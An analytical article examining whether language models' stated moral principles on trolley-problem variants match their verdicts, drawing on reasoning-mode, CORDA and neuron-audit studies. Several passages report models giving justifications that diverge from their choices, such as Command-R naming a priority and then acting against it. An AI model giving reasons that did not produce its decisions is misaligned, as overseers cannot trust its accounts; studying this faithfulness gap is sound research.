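| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Not permissible | Not reported | It directly causes a death and treats the stranger merely as a means |
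| Qwen3.5-397B | Not permissible | Not reported | It violates the stranger's rights by treating them merely as a means |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Permissible | Permissible | Saving five people produces more well-being than saving one |

The paper doesn't list footbridge verdicts with reasoning on, but its other figures show that Gemini's and Claude's didn't change. Reasoning changed only one of Gemini's 100 verdicts, on a different trolley case. It also changed only one of Claude's, which must have been on a reworded scenario, because Claude's verdicts matched on all ten reworded pairs with reasoning off and on nine with it on.

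None of the printed reasons mentions physical force. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek and Qwen objected to causing death or harm "directly", which could be a vague reference to the push, but the principles they stated don't include directness. One answer per model is also a small sample. OpenAI's reasoning models approved of the push in 43 to 71 percent of their answers to Himmelreich's description of the case, so a single explanation may not represent a model's other answers.

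All five models called their approval in the switch case utilitarian. DeepSeek's principle was that an act is right if it maximizes utility and minimizes suffering, which would also require the push in the footbridge case. But its principle there was that using someone merely as a means is wrong "regardless of the consequences". Each principle fits its own case, but the two contradict each other, and Qwen's two principles conflict in the same way. GPT-5.5 mentioned in the switch case that the worker isn't used as a means as directly as in other variants, but left this out of its principle. Claude attached a condition to its principle, but the printed answer ends before the condition appears.

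### A consistency test

If a principle governs a model's verdicts, it should predict them in cases that involve only one of the two factors, harm as a means or personal force. If the principle is against using people, the model should reject the loop case but may accept the obstacle collide case, in which Joe runs into a man who isn't needed for the rescue. If the principle is against personal force, the model should reject the obstacle collide case but may accept the loop case.

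| What the model objects to | Switch | Loop | Obstacle collide | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the victim | Accept | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Personal force | Accept | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Only the two together | Accept | Accept | Accept | Reject |

DeepSeek's and Qwen's verdicts don't match the principle the models cite, because both models accepted the loop case, as the small models playing personas usually did. Their verdicts fit an objection either to force alone or to force combined with harm as a means. Only the obstacle collide case could distinguish the two, and the paper reports no verdict on a case like that.

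The two models may have accepted the loop case because, like some philosophers, they don't count it as treating the man "merely" as a means, or because they missed that the track loops back. Their explanations of the loop verdicts would help settle this, but the paper doesn't include them.

Claude and GPT-5.5 pass, since they rejected both the push and the loop. This is weaker support for their stated principle than it seems, because they also rejected other cases. With reasoning off, five of the 15 trolley cases divided the models:

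| Case | Claude | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek | Qwen | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| Self-sacrifice | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| Loop | Reject | Reject | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Child against adults | Reject | Reject | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Self-driving car | Reject | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |

The votes on the loop case match those on the child-against-adults case, whose title suggests that it varies who is in danger, not whether the plan uses anyone. Differences in strictness alone would produce the whole table, with Claude the strictest model and Gemini the most permissive. So Claude and GPT-5.5 may have rejected the loop because they reject most contested cases. The paper doesn't print the scenarios' wording, so this explanation is as uncertain as the one based on means.

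Gemini cited the greatest net benefit and accepted all five cases, which is consistent. But the 15 trolley cases also include a transplant, presumably the one in which a surgeon sacrifices one patient to save five, and all five models gave the same verdict on it with reasoning off. Most likely they all rejected it, which contradicts Gemini's stated principle, but if they all accepted it, the other four models departed from theirs.

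### People show nearly the opposite pattern

Studies by Hauser and colleagues and by Cushman and colleagues found that people often can't name the distinction between harm as a means and harm as a side effect, even when their judgments follow it. People do generally cite physical contact when it explains their judgments.

The four models did the reverse, citing the means distinction and leaving out the push. Their training probably explains this. Philosophers often explain the footbridge case by saying that it treats a person as a mere means, and a model can repeat this explanation even if something else produced its verdict. So a principle that a model cites may not have affected its verdict, although a principle may affect people's verdicts even when they fail to name it.

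The comparison isn't quite fair, because researchers asked the models and the people different questions. The models had to choose an ethical framework and state a principle, which invites philosophical vocabulary, while the people had to explain why they had judged two similar stories differently. A researcher could give DeepSeek the same task by showing it its own verdicts on the loop and footbridge cases and asking it to justify the difference. "It uses the victim as a means" wouldn't be an adequate answer, because it is true of both cases.

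### Explanations change more often than verdicts

If a model's verdict followed from its principle, the two should usually change together. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, turning reasoning on changed the ethical framework that models named more often than it changed their verdicts:

| Model | Verdict changed | Framework changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% |
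| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 15% |

Some of this difference is probably noise. A model can choose among six frameworks but only two verdicts. Even when the researcher repeated the same request in the same mode, the framework varied on 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios, and the verdict on at most 7.

The study also checked whether each framework label matched the model's reasoning text by counting terms typical of each framework, such as "greatest good" for utilitarian reasoning and "mere means" for deontological reasoning, which judges acts by duties and rights. The label matched the dominant vocabulary in at least 90 percent of cases for DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemini, 58 percent for GPT-5.5 and 24 percent for Claude. Claude's figure comes from only 25 of its 286 reasoning texts because the others contained none of the listed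 terms.

DeepSeek and Qwen had the best match between label and reasoning, yet they are the models whose verdicts in the loop case contradict the principle they gave in the footbridge case. A match between a model's label and its reasoning doesn't show that either one determined the verdict. The deontological label is also too broad for this purpose, since it covers both a ban on using people and a ban on pushing them.

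The reasons a model gives also depend on when it gives them. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave models 640 dilemmas about a self-driving car that must hit one of two groups. Models that reasoned before deciding cited mostly duties and fairness, while models that explained a decision afterwards cited mostly outcomes. None of these dilemmas involves pushing or using a victim, so they don't directly test either distinction. But since explaining afterwards shifted the reasons toward outcomes, it is unlikely that the models cited the means principle only because they had to explain themselves after deciding.

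### Giving the model an explicit ranking

*CORDA* gives models a principle and checks whether they follow it. It tests ten models of up to 26 billion parameters, with and without a ranked list of moral rules in the prompt. One list ranks a ban on direct physical harm to humans first and minimizing the number of humans harmed second. Another omits the ban, so a model that follows it should push the person off the footbridge.

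When given no ranking to follow, nine models made choices that scored highest on the ranking that begins with the prohibition. The score is an average of how well the choices satisfy each rule, weighted toward the higher rules. If the prohibition has twice the weight of the rule about numbers, and each rule counts as either satisfied (1) or broken (0), refusing to push scores (2 × 1 + 1 × 0) ÷ 3 = 0.67 and pushing scores 0.33. Without the prohibition, refusing scores 0 and pushing scores 1. A model that refuses to push therefore appears to put the prohibition first, whatever its reason for refusing.

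The result about the nine models also depends on comparing scores across rankings. The paper itself advises against this, because the rankings contain different rules and a model's trained habits satisfy some rules more easily than others.

The choices are better evidence. All ten models pulled the lever in over 90 percent of runs. In the footbridge case, nine chose not to push in more than half of runs, even when the ranking in the prompt required the push. Refusals can't explain this result, because nine of the ten models refused less than 2.6 percent of prompts overall.

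When the ranking did begin with the prohibition, most models scored between 0.87 and 0.99 out of 1. These scores don't show that the models applied the rule, since most would have refused to push anyway. Adding a ranking to the prompt raised a model's average score across the study's four rankings by only 0.013 to 0.050.

*CORDA*'s lifeboat and transplant cases help identify what the models objected to. Under the ranking that only minimizes harm, the models were even less willing to throw someone overboard or harvest a patient's organs than to push someone off the footbridge. The lifeboat plan doesn't need the victim, so an objection to using people as means can't explain the refusal to throw someone overboard, but an objection to direct physical harm can. That objection also fits the lever, footbridge and transplant cases, since pulling the lever is the only method that doesn't involve attacking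 anyone.

This is the best evidence in either study that something close to personal force affects models' verdicts, although these aren't the same models that cited the means principle. It isn't conclusive, because the four stories also differ in many other ways. For instance, a surgeon has special duties to a patient. *CORDA* attributes the refusals to safety training that discourages violent answers, but doesn't test this explanation.

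*CORDA* doesn't analyze the models' justifications systematically, but one example it prints shows that a justification can diverge sharply from a choice. Command-R 7B, a small model from Cohere, had to choose between a maintenance worker and four robots in a burning building, under a ranking that put minimizing harm to humans first. It wrote that this was the highest priority, then chose to push the worker off a ledge because the robots could help rescue people in the future.

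### Looking inside Llama

Researchers can also look for the two distinctions in a model's internal activity instead of its explanations. The audit of Llama 3.1 8B by Dasdan and colleagues includes one lever prompt and one footbridge prompt. The software listed and described the most active neurons and scored each neuron's activity relative to that neuron's usual extremes. The researchers labeled a neuron "ethics-related" if its description contained a word from a fixed list, such as "harm", "duty" or "dilemma", and then removed obvious false matches.

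| | Lever | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics-related share of listed neurons | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Rank of the first ethics-related neuron | 4 | 3 |
| Ethics-related neurons in the top ten | 2 | 2 |
| Its score relative to the top neuron's | 0.62 | 0.89 |

Only the last row differs much, and that difference is unremarkable, since the same ratio ranged from 0.49 to 0.99 across 15 versions of the switch case with different mechanisms. The word list also contains no term for using or pushing a person, so even a large difference wouldn't have shown which distinction the model was responding to.

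The clearest contrast was between trolley prompts and other moral questions. The first ethics-related neuron had a median rank of 3 in the 31 trolley variants, compared with 9 in a mixed set of dilemmas and policy questions and 9 in a set of role-playing scenarios. Much of this difference depends on one neuron, whose description mentions ethical dilemmas and saving people. Without its label, the median ranks in the two groups of trolley variants would be 6 and 7.

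The researchers coded verdicts only for those 31 variants, all of which are versions of the switch case. None involves using the victim or pushing him, so the verdicts can't test either distinction. They are also too few to support most other comparisons. The model recommended intervening in 11 of the 15 prompts that varied the mechanism (73 percent) and in 8 of the 16 that varied the people (50 percent). The margin of error for that 23-point difference is:

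1.96 × √(0.73 × 0.27/15 + 0.50 × 0.50/16) ≈ 0.33

That is 33 points in either direction, so the true difference could easily be zero. The neuron data and the verdicts also come from separate runs of each prompt, so the audit can't link a particular pattern of activity to a particular answer.

To test whether a model's internal activity reflects the means distinction, a researcher would have to find activity that differs between the loop and man-in-front cases. The researcher would then check whether suppressing that activity changes the model's verdict on the loop case but not on the man-in-front case.
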